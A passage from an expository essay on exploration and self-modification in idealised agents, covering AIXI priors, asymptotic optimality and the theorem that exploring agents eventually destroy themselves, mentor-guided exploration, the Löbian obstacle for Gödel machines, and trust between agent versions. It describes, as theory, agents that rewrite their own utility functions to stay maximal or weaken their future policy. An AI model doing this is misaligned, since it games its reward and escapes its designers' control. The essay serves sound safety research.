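Someone might choose a prior like this by accident, because AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language. For ε = 0.05, a program written for an ordinary reference machine needs only five extra bits to run on the one that produces the dogmatic prior. Translating in the other direction takes more bits, since the translation has to include π. Leike and Hutter think we should regard such languages as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one.

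They also construct an indifference prior for agents with a limited lifetime. It effectively scrambles the agent's actions with a random code, so that every sequence of actions has the same expected reward and all policies count as optimal. A Gödel machine with this prior could never prove a strict target theorem. Under the relaxed version, it could make any rewrite, provided that making the rewrite did not itself reduce expected reward.

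The prior does less harm in some cases. Later punishments don't deter an agent that maximizes only its next reward, and Leike and Hutter note that AIXI with a one-step horizon succeeds at predicting sequences. The prior also does less harm in ergodic Markov decision processes, where the agent can observe the state of its surroundings and can always get from any state to any other. These environments contain no traps, so the agent can recover from every experiment. If the agent also becomes more and more patient, the Bayes-optimal policy eventually does as well as possible.

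### Agents that must try everything

The usual remedy for a bad prior is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. The aim is a guarantee that holds in every environment. Write V*(h) for the highest value that any policy can achieve after history h, and V^π(h) for the value of the agent's own policy π. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

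V*(h) − V^π(h) → 0

as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero, which allows occasional expensive experiments forever.

Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so they don't penalize it for earlier mistakes it can no longer undo. The definitions have to be this lenient, because no agent could satisfy a stricter one in all environments. Leike and Hutter describe an environment where the agent's first choice between two actions leads to either maximum rewards forever or none at all. In a second environment, the outcomes of the two actions are swapped, and the agent can't know beforehand which environment it is in.

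Tor Lattimore's BayesExp achieves the weak guarantee. It follows the Bayes-optimal policy unless the information it expects to gain from a burst of pure exploration is above a threshold. It then explores for the whole burst, like one of Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents. The threshold falls over time. Bursts become rarer because the prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, but they always remain possible. Thompson sampling, applied to whole environments over longer and longer periods, also gives the weak guarantee.

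Leike and Hutter listed the strong guarantee as impossible, citing a proof from 2011. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the impossibility applies only to deterministic agents. Inq, which he developed with Cohen and others, explores at random, with a probability that depends on how much it could learn from bursts of exploration of various lengths. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if its discounting is geometric or similar. Simpler rules don't achieve this in general environments. For example, epsilon-greedy with an exploration probability of 1/t at step t can miss an effect that appears only very rarely.

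These agents would all keep returning to the second action in the earlier example until they found that it had started to give reward. They would also keep returning to every other action, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this has drastic consequences in a dangerous environment.

Their theorem is about an event E, which can be anything that might happen to the agent, including its destruction. E is accessible infinitely often if a recognisable kind of situation keeps coming up in which some fixed course of action, lasting k steps, would bring about E with at least some probability ε. The theorem needs two conditions:

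- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
- In the true environment, no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. Cohen and colleagues call this the No Heaven Assumption.

If both are true and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 either E happens or E stops being accessible. If the agent is only weakly asymptotically optimal, either E happens or opportunities for it stop coming up regularly.

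An example shows how the proof works. Suppose that a robot regularly passes a cliff but drives towards the edge only five times. A second environment is identical, except that a sixth attempt leads to maximum rewards forever. A program could compute this environment, so the robot's guarantee has to cover it. The robot never makes a sixth attempt, so it can't tell the two environments apart and behaves identically in both. In the second one, it passes up maximum rewards every time it comes to the cliff, so the gap between V* and V^π never closes, which contradicts the guarantee. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts, so the robot must drive towards the edge infinitely often.

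If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, the robot has at most about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. In the long run it is certain to be destroyed, unless something takes away its ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call that incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it could no longer do itself serious harm. They compare it to a psychiatric hospital where patients can't have pens.

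One of the three remembers wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he would never know.

### How much the theorem rules out

Cohen and colleagues report that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything infinitely often, whether or not the No Heaven Assumption holds. We might object to the assumption because an agent that had found permanent, nearly maximal rewards could safely stop exploring, but these three agents would keep exploring even then, so they would still be in danger.

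The word "incapacitated" is open to more doubt. The theorem covers any event, and destruction, under a particular definition, might become inaccessible for some odd reason that leaves the agent perfectly capable. Cohen and colleagues concede this, which is partly why they don't commit to a definition. However, a fence along the cliff would not normally make destruction inaccessible if the robot could still take the fence down.

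The theorem also gives no timescale. It concerns an agent that acts forever, while Schmidhuber's gasoline robot operates for at most a hundred years. An agent whose bursts of exploration become rare quickly enough might well survive that long. But it would then be guaranteed to find the best policy only in the distant future, which is of little use to a robot with a limited lifetime.

I think the strongest objection is to the range of environments considered. The cliff argument depends on a world in which driving over the edge for the sixth time brings endless rewards, and no sensible engineer would worry about that possibility.

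An agent with a narrower M would have no such obligation. But its guarantee would cover only the environments in M, and someone would have to decide beforehand which possibilities to leave out. Most reinforcement learning research leaves out traps by assuming that the environment is ergodic. Cohen and colleagues accept that this assumption has led to useful designs, but warn that an agent built on it may fail catastrophically in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

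The guarantee itself may be the wrong goal. Leike and Hutter had already noticed that an agent can satisfy weak asymptotic optimality by walking into a trap, because the best policy inside a trap is often very simple. They also noted that BayesExp has to take actions it considers likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. These problems make AIXI's habit of giving up look better, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable.

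A Gödel machine that maximises expected utility under a prior has no asymptotic guarantee, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But if its initial program e were Inq or BayesExp, it would run dangerous experiments until it could prove, from axioms about the danger, that it should stop.

### Exploring under a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that chooses its own actions only when it exploits, by maximising expected reward under its current beliefs. To explore, it hands control to a mentor, who may be a human or an existing program that people trust. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but should know how to act safely.

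Mentee starts with a prior over environments and another over the policies that the mentor might be following. From these it calculates V(m,k), the information that it could have expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps of mentoring. The probability of handing over control is

β = Σₘ Σₖ [ 1/(m²(m+1)) ] × min{ 1, (η/m) V(m,k) }

where m runs over all positive whole numbers, k runs from 0 to m − 1 as far as the history allows, and η is a constant that sets how keen the agent is to explore. The fractions in front add up to 1, so β is never more than 1. Including the recent past in the sum makes it possible for a useful stretch of mentoring to run its full length.

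Cohen and colleagues prove two results about Mentee, assuming that its effective horizon stays bounded and the mentor's true policy is among those it considers. The probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor goes to zero, because there is only a finite amount to learn, and in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. Either result alone would be easy to get. For example, an agent that always asked for help would match its mentor.

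Mentee was tested on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which, once entered, gave −30 on every step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over twenty runs, Mentee collected more reward than the mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

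The comparison is a little uneven because only Mentee had access to somebody who knew where the traps were. It shows that a small amount of safe guidance can help a lot, which is less surprising than it would be if all the agents had started with the same information. The test also didn't include an ordinary Bayesian agent that explores only when its prior justifies it. That agent might have avoided some of the traps by staying put, but found fewer dispensers.

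Cohen and colleagues also point out that Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts on its own beliefs, it may generalise badly and walk into a trap that the mentor never came near. They think it is better to let the mentor veto dangerous actions if it can recognise them as they come up. They doubt that this would always work, because a mentor may avoid a long and unfamiliar sequence of actions without being able to see that it is dangerous. Other researchers restrict the agent to actions it can probably undo, or let it practise in a simulation first.

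A Gödel machine could treat a request for help as another action that e' might take. To prove that asking was worthwhile, it would need axioms about the mentor, such as that the mentor never enters a trap and knows more about arm B than the machine does. A programmer may find these easier to supply than a full description of the dangers. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising a child, whose parents try to make sure that an experiment can end in a broken arm but not a broken neck.

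## Finding out by proof or by trial

A machine with no mentor to ask can learn by computing what follows from things it already knows. It can also learn by acting, such as by pulling arm B, which lets it find out something that it could not have derived from its axioms. Both take up part of a Gödel machine's single lifetime.

### Dividing the time

The initial program runs e and the proof searcher side by side, and a programmer decides how much time each gets. The first rewrite on Schmidhuber's list of eight, which he counts among the simplest, changes only how that time is divided.

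The reward lost to the search depends on what e could have done with the time. Suppose first that the arms are slow and the searcher works in the gaps between pulls. Then e still collects 0.6 from arm A on every pull. But the value of trying B once falls by 0.025 with each pull, and the trial is worthwhile only if at least nine pulls remain. A proof that takes more than eleven of the twenty pulls to find is therefore too late.

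If the search uses processor time that e needs, a search as long as one pull loses 0.6 in reward. That is more than twice the 0.285 that the single trial can gain, so the machine would do better not to look for the proof. The Bayes-optimal policy gains 1.16 over twenty pulls, so the machine could give up one pull to find it, but not two. With a thousand pulls left, the single trial gains about 24.8, and a search for it could take up to 39 pulls and still leave a net gain.

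If the machine knew how much work the proof needed, it should do all of it immediately, because searching at half speed takes as many pulls away from e in total and delays e'. The reason to share time is that the machine doesn't know whether there is a proof to find. Even so, a machine that spent half of a twenty-pull life searching and found nothing would lose 6 of the 12 points.

The searcher also has to divide its share among many proof techniques. In Schmidhuber's version, each technique w has a probability P(w) that the programmer fixes in advance. In phase i, the searcher runs each sufficiently probable technique for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps and then undoes its effects on working memory. A technique with a probability of 1/1,000 that needs 10,000 steps will finish in phase 24, by which time the searcher may have used nearly 34 million steps. Schmidhuber proves that the delay is at most a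 constant multiple of the technique's running time, but the constant is roughly 1/P(w), so the search could easily take up all of a short lifetime.

### Turning observations into theorems

The instruction state2theorem turns the machine's memory into theorems. It can add, for example, the theorem that bits 6 to 9 of s were "1001" at time 7,775,555. The searcher doesn't have to derive this from the initial state, because the computation has already shown it to be true. A derivation would have to follow every relevant step since the machine started. Schmidhuber remarks that running a program is sometimes the fastest way to determine its output.

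If e has stored a failed pull of B as a 0, state2theorem can turn that record into a theorem for later proofs to use as a premise. The theorem records only what was in memory at one moment. It establishes that B failed once, but what the machine can prove about how often B will fail in future still depends on the axioms. The machine could presumably also run a copy of e' on made-up results and see which arm the copy picks, if it can prove that the copy behaves like the original.

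In Schmidhuber's example, the searcher calls state2theorem at time 7,770,000, and the theorem is labelled with a time 5,555 steps later because checking and reading memory take time. Some bits, such as the pointer to the instruction the machine is executing, change while the machine reads them, so state2theorem first checks whether the bits would stay the same and does nothing if they might not. The machine can sometimes deduce a value that it can't read this way.

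### Why one life is too short for testing policies

A simpler design would try whole policies and keep the best. Leonid Levin's Universal Search, from 1973, does something like this for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number. It runs many candidate programs, gives the more probable ones more time, and stops when one produces a correct answer.

Schmidhuber points out that an agent with a single life can't use this method, because a policy's value is the reward it brings over that whole life, and one full test would use up the life. In the two-arm problem, a machine that fully tested "always choose B" would have no pulls left in which to use what it had learnt.

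Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, acknowledges a similar limit in his search method, which reuses programs that solved earlier tasks. He designed it for environments that can return to their starting state after each attempt. A simulated robot arm can do this, but a real one may not be able to.

He also shows that a policy can pass every test and still fail on the next one. On the nth trial, an agent may open one of two boxes. The left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2ⁿ. The left box is better on each of the first nine trials, with 900 francs against 512 on the ninth, so a search for the policy with the best results would choose the left box. On the tenth trial the right box is better, with 1,024 francs against 1,000. To switch in time, the agent has to work out the pattern and predict a reward it has never seen.

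Pulling B once takes much less time than testing it for a whole life, but the result is evidence about the other nineteen pulls only because the axioms state that B's success rate never changes. Any test shorter than a life needs a similar assumption for the machine to reason from. The Gödel machine is meant to replace long tests, wherever it can, with faster proofs of how they would turn out. It still finds those proofs by trial and error, which works because checking a proof is quick and the searcher can wipe its working memory after a failed attempt.

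### What a computation is worth

A machine could decide whether to keep computing in the same way as it decides whether to pull B. *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out the rule that Russell and Wefald proposed in 1991, in which the value of a computation c, given the agent's beliefs b, is

VOC(c, b) = expected improvement in the decision − expected cost of computing

as *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains, on the assumption that the agent continues optimally after c. When no computation has a positive value, the agent stops and takes the action that looks best. I. J. Good had suggested using this idea to control search in chess in 1968, a year after his theorem on free evidence.

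Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, study the case where every computation has the same cost c. If the agent stops after N computations, and μᵢ is then the expected utility of option i, its method of computing is worth

E[ maxᵢ μᵢ − cN ]

They prove that the best method uses, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c. Suppose the agent has a blueprint of arm B and can simulate pulls, losing 0.1 points for each one. Perfect information about B is worth 1.8 points over twenty pulls, so the agent should run at most eighteen simulations on average. It may run more in a particular case, because if simulated successes and failures keep balancing out, it may remain as uncertain as it was at the start and have the same reason to continue. It can then lose more points on simulations than the decision is worth.

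An obvious shortcut is to compute only when one more computation would be worthwhile by itself. Hay and colleagues show that this rule never leads to computing when it would be better to stop, but often leads to stopping too early. In the earlier case, where arm A yields 0.7, only two successes in a row could change the machine's choice. A single simulation therefore has no value by itself, and a machine following the rule would run none. Yet over twenty pulls, simulating B once, and again only after a success, is worthwhile as long as the penalty for each simulation is less than about 0.49.

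Simulated pulls also differ from real ones because a real pull of a poor arm loses reward, whereas a simulation takes the same computation whichever arm it concerns. Hay and colleagues point out that bandit rules such as UCB therefore simulate unpromising options too rarely, and that they include no rule for when to stop. To test this, the group changed a Go program that used a UCB-based method to choose which moves to simulate. The new version chose its first simulated move by the value of information and saved unused simulations for later turns. On a small board, with 10,000 simulations per turn, it won 64% of its games against the original.

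An agent cannot choose computations by giving each option its own index, as Gittins did for bandit arms, because the best computation can depend on the other options available. In one example, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and finding out either value costs 0.2. If there is a third option worth 0, the agent should start by finding out the value of the first option. If the third option is worth 1, it should start with the second.

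### Deciding how long to decide

To apply the rule to proof search, the machine needs an estimate of the searcher's chance of success. Suppose the machine gives up 0.6 in reward by searching for as long as one pull takes, and the searcher might find the Bayes-optimal policy in that time. The search is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is somewhat better than even. Estimating that chance also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on the estimate.

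In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin observes that people do stop somewhere in this series, but that it is hard to explain what makes stopping rational. Computing the best answer at even one level can be impractical. Some simple versions of the problem of dividing time among computations are NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

Economists have the same trouble when they model people with limited reasoning ability. It seems inconsistent to assume that such a person picks the best possible decision procedure, or the best procedure for picking one. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, replies that if we continue this regress beyond any finite number of levels, we get a description of all the person's options as he perceives them, including every way of refining his perceptions. He can then choose whichever seems best. This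 defends the economist's model, but it isn't a procedure a machine could run. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, reviews two other replies. One is to relax the standards of rationality, and the other is to judge behaviour by whether the deliberation behind it was rational.

Another approach gives the problem to the designer. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian (1995) argue that no real system can meet the demands of perfect rationality. Russell and his colleagues developed an alternative, bounded optimality, in which the designer looks for the best program that the machine's hardware can run. The machine then doesn't have to justify how long it thinks, though finding such a program is usually hard.

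Schmidhuber claims that a Gödel machine reduces all these levels to one. A proved target theorem already covers the option of searching further and the effects of later rewrites, so the machine needs no separate theorem about how good it will be at improving itself.

This covers the decision to stop searching once the machine has a proof, but it doesn't show that the search was worth starting. Suppose the searcher uses up one pull and then proves that the single trial of B is worthwhile. With nineteen pulls left, the trial gains 0.26, so the machine is right to make the rewrite. But the machine lost 0.6 by using a pull to search, so its expected total is 0.34 lower than that of a machine with no proof searcher. Until it finds its first proof, the machine divides its time as its programmer chose. The regress ends at that choice, with no proof that it was a good place to end.

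### Testing whatever promises more

Ordinary probability theory is little help in estimating what a search will find, because an agent that follows it perfectly already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including whatever its searcher would prove. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) starts from this problem. In its example, one option pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, either 0 or 1, and the other pays 0.6. Under standard theory, the agent should work out the digit, but nobody can, so it seems sensible to take the 0.6.

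Their theory covers agents that face an endless series of decisions. In each round t, the agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as aₜ, and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also has a list of hypotheses, each of which is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward hₜ. The agent has to satisfy two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the average of aₜ − rₜ is not above zero.
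- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations in some set of rounds M. The hypothesis's record, the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the tests so far, must fall without limit as the agent goes on rejecting it.

Suppose an agent always chooses arm A and estimates its reward at 0.6. It meets the first condition, but if its list includes "choose B, and expect 0.85", it fails the second because it keeps rejecting a higher promise without ever testing it. If B is good and yields 0.9 on average, tests will improve the record, and the agent will eventually have to raise its estimate to at least 0.85. To avoid overestimating, it must then choose B to earn that much. If B is poor, each test worsens the record by 0.65 on average, and the agent can keep choosing A as long as it occasionally tests B again.

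The digits of π work in a similar way. Suppose in each round the agent can take a new, remote digit or a known sum x. Following the hypothesis "take x, and expect x" always earns the expected amount, and following "take the digit, and expect slightly less than 1/2" earns at least the expected amount on average if the digits are unpredictable. The agent therefore has to average at least the larger of x and 1/2, so it must nearly always take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the known sum when x is above 1/2.

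Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent using an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance so it can bid again later. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n i²) in round n.

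Suppose the only hypotheses are hypothesis 1, "choose A, and expect 0.6", and hypothesis 2, "choose B, and expect 0.85". Hypothesis 2 needs a balance above 0.6 to win, which it first has in round 7. If B fails, the balance drops almost to zero, and the agent next tests B in round 73. If B fails again, the agent tests it a third time in round 800. This agent always returns to B, at longer and longer intervals, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent in the last section's discounted problem gave B up for good after one failure.

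The order of the list matters a great deal. If "choose B" were hypothesis 10, the agent would not test it until about 6 × 10²⁵ rounds had passed. A hypothesis's position on the list, which a programmer has to choose, has much the same effect as a prior.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses on its list. If it could run in the same amount of time, the list would include a hypothesis that computed the agent's choice, recommended a different option and promised 1. The agent would reject this hypothesis forever without ever following it, which violates the coverage condition. So the agent can't be one of the programs on its own list.

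An agent that satisfies coverage has to try an unproven option B eventually, and can stop relying on it only because of bad results. A Gödel machine, by contrast, keeps e until it has proved that e' is better.

In return, it gets a much weaker guarantee. The two conditions concern only the long run, so an agent could satisfy both and still waste all of its first twenty pulls. They also count only the current round's reward, which leaves out the value of what the agent learns from a test. To compare e and e' in this framework, we could treat a whole game of twenty pulls as one round and let the agent play many games, with a new arm B each time. The single trial then yields an expected 12.285 points a game, or about 0.614 a pull, compared with 0.6 for A. But the total from one game typically varies by about 4.3 points, so the agent would need roughly 900 games to detect the difference with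 any confidence. A proof needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but it is worthless if B's real chance of being good is far from 0.3.

Testing every program that promises a high reward is also dangerous for an agent that can be destroyed. "Drive over the cliff, and expect a reward of 1" is a short program, and a robot that never otherwise expects a reward of 1 would have to test it sooner or later. A Gödel machine with an axiom about falling could reject the program without running it.

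## Whether the modified agent will use the result well

The single trial of arm B is worthwhile only because the agent keeps B after a success and returns to A after a failure. An agent that did the reverse could expect only about 7.7 points over twenty pulls, compared with 12 for always choosing A. Even if the agent follows the right rule, it would do better never to try B if it stores the wrong result more than about one time in sixteen and acts on the stored result.

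Before a machine rewrites e to run the trial, it therefore needs a reason to trust the program that will receive the result.

### Fixing the response in advance

The e' in the earlier worked proof contained both the trial and a rule for what to do next. The machine could prove what that code would do by following its instructions once for a success and once for a failure. Longer plans need more checking, but the reasoning is the same. A table of 210 entries is enough for the Bayes-optimal policy over twenty pulls, with one entry for each record of successes and failures that B could have before a pull.

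A different rewrite would pull B, store the result, and let the proof searcher work out how to respond. This makes more sense for the gasoline robot. It might find a depot, a bridge or fresh tyre tracks in the next valley, and it would probably never set out if it first had to decide how to respond to every possible discovery.

But the machine then has to prove that the searcher is likely enough, or quick enough, to act on the result. Suppose that e' returns to A after the trial and stays there until the searcher finds a proof that it should switch to B. If the searcher either finds this proof at once or never finds it, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of finding it after a success is above 40%. If the searcher is certain to find the proof but slow, the trial is worthwhile only if the proof comes within eleven pulls. The machine must also show that any rewrite the searcher makes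 will be a good one, which raises a problem in logic.

### The Löbian obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. It describes a difficulty now called the Löbian obstacle.

Let T be the formal system in which the machine proves its theorems. After the trial, the modified machine will also use T. The original machine would like to argue as follows:

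1. The modified machine will make a rewrite only if T proves that the rewrite is useful.
2. If T proves that a rewrite is useful, then it is useful.
3. Therefore any rewrite that the modified machine makes will be useful.

The first step follows from the code. The machine has to prove the second within T, which it already relies on for everything else, but a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 severely limits when it can. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P itself.

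Gödel's second incompleteness theorem explains why. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P", and add "P is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that T does not prove P. This amounts to proving its own consistency, because the extra axiom causes a contradiction only if T proves P. By Gödel's theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the enlarged system must be inconsistent, and T therefore proves P.

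So unless T can already prove P, it can't prove that a proof of P would be trustworthy. If T could prove this for every statement, it could prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The machine can accept the second step for "switching to B after a success is useful", because it can prove that statement directly, but then it could just as well have written the switch into e'. It can't accept the second step for rewrites it hasn't thought of yet, and those were the reason for leaving the response to the searcher.

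One way to avoid this problem is to give the original machine a stronger system than the modified one. If T⁺ is T with the added axiom that everything T proves is true, a machine using T⁺ can trust one that uses T. The machine using T must give its own successor a still weaker system. A machine that starts with ten such levels can approve ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

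Trusting later versions without any such justification is no better. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain in *Embedded Agency* that agents that do this tend to put tasks off forever because they can always do them later. Such a machine might conclude at every step that its successor will try arm B, and leave the trial to the successor. With twenty pulls, the machine can see that no successor will be left to run the trial after the last one, but without a fixed end it may never run the experiment.

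A limited lifetime also weakens the obstacle. The searcher can take only a limited number of steps before the last pull, so the machine could in principle trace what it would do after each result and check every rewrite it would make. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out. But the machine would have to do this thinking before the experiment, for every possible result, whereas waiting would let it think about only the result it got.

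*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) also gives a positive result for small changes. It considers agents very similar to Gödel machines, which approve a change only if they can prove that it is safe in a certain sense. Fallenstein and Soares expect an advanced agent to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture intact, and they show that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, their agent can justify such minor changes. This is encouraging for rewrites that alter only e, but a proof that the later machine is safe doesn't show that it will use the result well enough to recover the 0.19 points that the trial is expected to lose.

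### What the target theorem covers

Schmidhuber would answer that his design needs no separate theorem about later rewrites, because both sides of the target theorem already include whatever the searcher does afterwards.

I think this answer and the Löbian objection are both correct. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem describes what follows once the machine has proved a target theorem, while the Löbian obstacle limits which target theorems it can prove. Including later rewrites in the utility makes the comparison correct but harder to carry out.

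The machine needs an upper limit on the utility of carrying on unchanged and a lower limit on the utility of running the experiment, and the lower limit is harder to establish. The value of perfect information provides the upper limit whether or not the searcher can be trusted. But a single bad rewrite after the trial could invalidate the lower limit. If switchprog deletes the searcher, the expected total is exactly 12.285, but if the searcher keeps running, the machine may be unable to rule out that T will one day "prove" something false and wreck e'.

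As a result, the machine may find it easier to approve an experiment that ends its ability to improve itself than one that preserves that ability. A less drastic solution would be for e' to lock, until the last pull, the code that runs the trial, or to let the searcher replace that code only with plans the machine has already checked.

### Trust between versions of an agent

People often trust their own later judgement without a proof, and an agent that reasons with probabilities might do the same. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on his observation. In the paper's definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if, given the opportunity to modify that version, it does not prefer to do so.

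Their agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before knowing its situation. One version chooses its whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for every policy that includes a modification, another behaves identically without one. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, since an agent that settles everything in one calculation isn't really trusting anybody. Such an agent resembles the rewrite whose code fixes the response in advance.

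Another version works out each response only when it needs it. Until then, it knows the rule it will use to choose, but not what it will choose. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent also has no strict preference for modifying itself, but they need strong assumptions. One is that each modification can change only one response. Another is that the agent values its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. In the two-arm problem, the agent would have to know that its response to a success will be worth 1.16 points before it has worked out that the response is to keep B.

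They call these results mathematical sketches. They expect that more realistic theorems will still have to limit self-modification, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good. At any finite time, some of the consequences are still to come.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, 2016) sets aside the difficulty of reasoning about oneself and considers an agent that evaluates every option perfectly. Each of the agent's actions can also change its future policy or its utility function. What the agent would do depends on how it values the future.

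| Value function | Utility function it applies to the future | Does it foresee its changed policy? | Effect of being able to self-modify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Yes | It adopts a utility function that is always at its maximum |
| Ignorant | Its present one | No | It may adopt a bad policy, because it sees no difference |
| Realistic | Its present one | Yes | Its later versions do as well as its original policy would have done |

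An ignorant agent could pull arm B and also rewrite itself to disregard the result, because it would value the pull as if it were still going to use what it learnt. A realistic agent would see that the rewrite made the pull useless. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless only for realistic agents, and their proof assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not to how its program is written. A Gödel machine seems to be realistic in this sense, because it judges a rewrite by its present utility function and its proof must account for how switchprog will change later behaviour.

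The result also requires the agent to choose perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2021) examines four kinds of imperfection. If the agent has slightly wrong goals, an inaccurate model of its environment or the wrong discount factor, the resulting harm does not grow over time. But if the agent sometimes picks an action that is slightly worse than the best one, the harm may grow exponentially.

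For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing arm A has a total value of 6. Suppose the agent sometimes accepts an option worth up to 0.06, or 1%, less than the best. It might then accept a rewrite that made it earn nothing from 44 steps ahead, because this would reduce its present value by only about 0.058. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself might be just as careless, but it would decide again at the 44th step, when earning nothing from then on would look like a loss of 6.

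This matters for experiments because much of their value comes later. When the agent writes the code for a distant response, an error in it seems minor. By the time the agent would consider the error serious, it may no longer have the code needed to detect it.

### When looking does harm

A later agent that reasons well may still misread the evidence, or change what it is observing by observing it. Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers expected utility, assumes that neither happens.

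In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe a larger version of Pettigrew's four-world example. A clock has sixty unmarked positions, and an observer who glances at it can locate the hand only to within one position. A bet on "odd" or on "even" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, and an observer who glances always takes the losing bet.

Ahmed and Salow also work out how blurred the glance must be for looking to guarantee a loss. Suppose that after looking, the observer gives each neighbouring position a probability y and the true position the rest. If y is above 1/4, looking guarantees a loss at some price for the bets. If the true position gets 0.8 and its neighbours 0.1 each, looking is a good idea. An observer who could tell exactly what evidence it had would avoid the loss, as in Pettigrew's example. Ahmed and Salow reply that it is disputed whether observers can always do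 this, so a theorem that depends on it is not a platitude.

They propose instead that a rational agent makes its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely, whether or not it ever learns the answer. For example, someone could program a computer to bet according to what a coin is made of, without finding that out themselves.

A self-modifying agent that fixes its response in e' does much the same. If the machine knows how its camera blurs the clock, it can work out beforehand that a reading centred on 52 comes up only when the hand is at 52, and write "bet on even" into e' for that reading. Each glance then gains 40 cents. If the machine left the bet to a later program that treated the reading as exact, it would lose 60 cents each time.

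Fixing the response also helps agents that don't maximise expected utility. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, argues that more free evidence is never worse for an agent that is certain to follow whichever plan was best beforehand. One of the examples concerns two lotteries with three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | First lottery pays | Second lottery pays |
|---|---|---|---|
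| w1 | 1/6 | 2 | −1 |
| w2 | 1/3 | 1 | 4 |
| w3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A risk-averse agent evaluates each lottery by starting from its worst payoff and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. At first it values the first lottery at 0.28 and the second at 0.14. If it learns that w3 has not happened, the values become 1.11 and 1.22, and it switches to the second. If it learns that w3 has happened, the choice makes no difference. Finding out whether w3 has happened therefore amounts to swapping the first lottery for the second, which the agent considers worse, so it would prefer not to find out. If it could rewrite itself to take the first lottery whatever it learnt, it would no longer have reason to avoid the information.

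The act of looking can mislead an agent even when the answer is irrelevant. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, imagines a reliable predictor who has filled two boxes. If she predicted that the agent would check whether it was raining, she put one dollar in the black box and nothing in the white one. If she predicted that it wouldn't check, she put two dollars in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely. Without checking, it takes the white box and expects a dollar. If it checks, it infers that she saw this coming and takes the black box, which by its earlier estimate is worth 50 cents. (This assumes causal decision theory, in which an agent considers only what its choice can bring about.)

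A fixed rule would help here too. If e' checked the weather and then took the white box regardless, the agent could still expect a dollar, because checking does not change what is already in the boxes. But if the predictor can read e' before she fills the boxes, a rewrite that includes checking does change their contents, and the agent can get at most one dollar instead of two.

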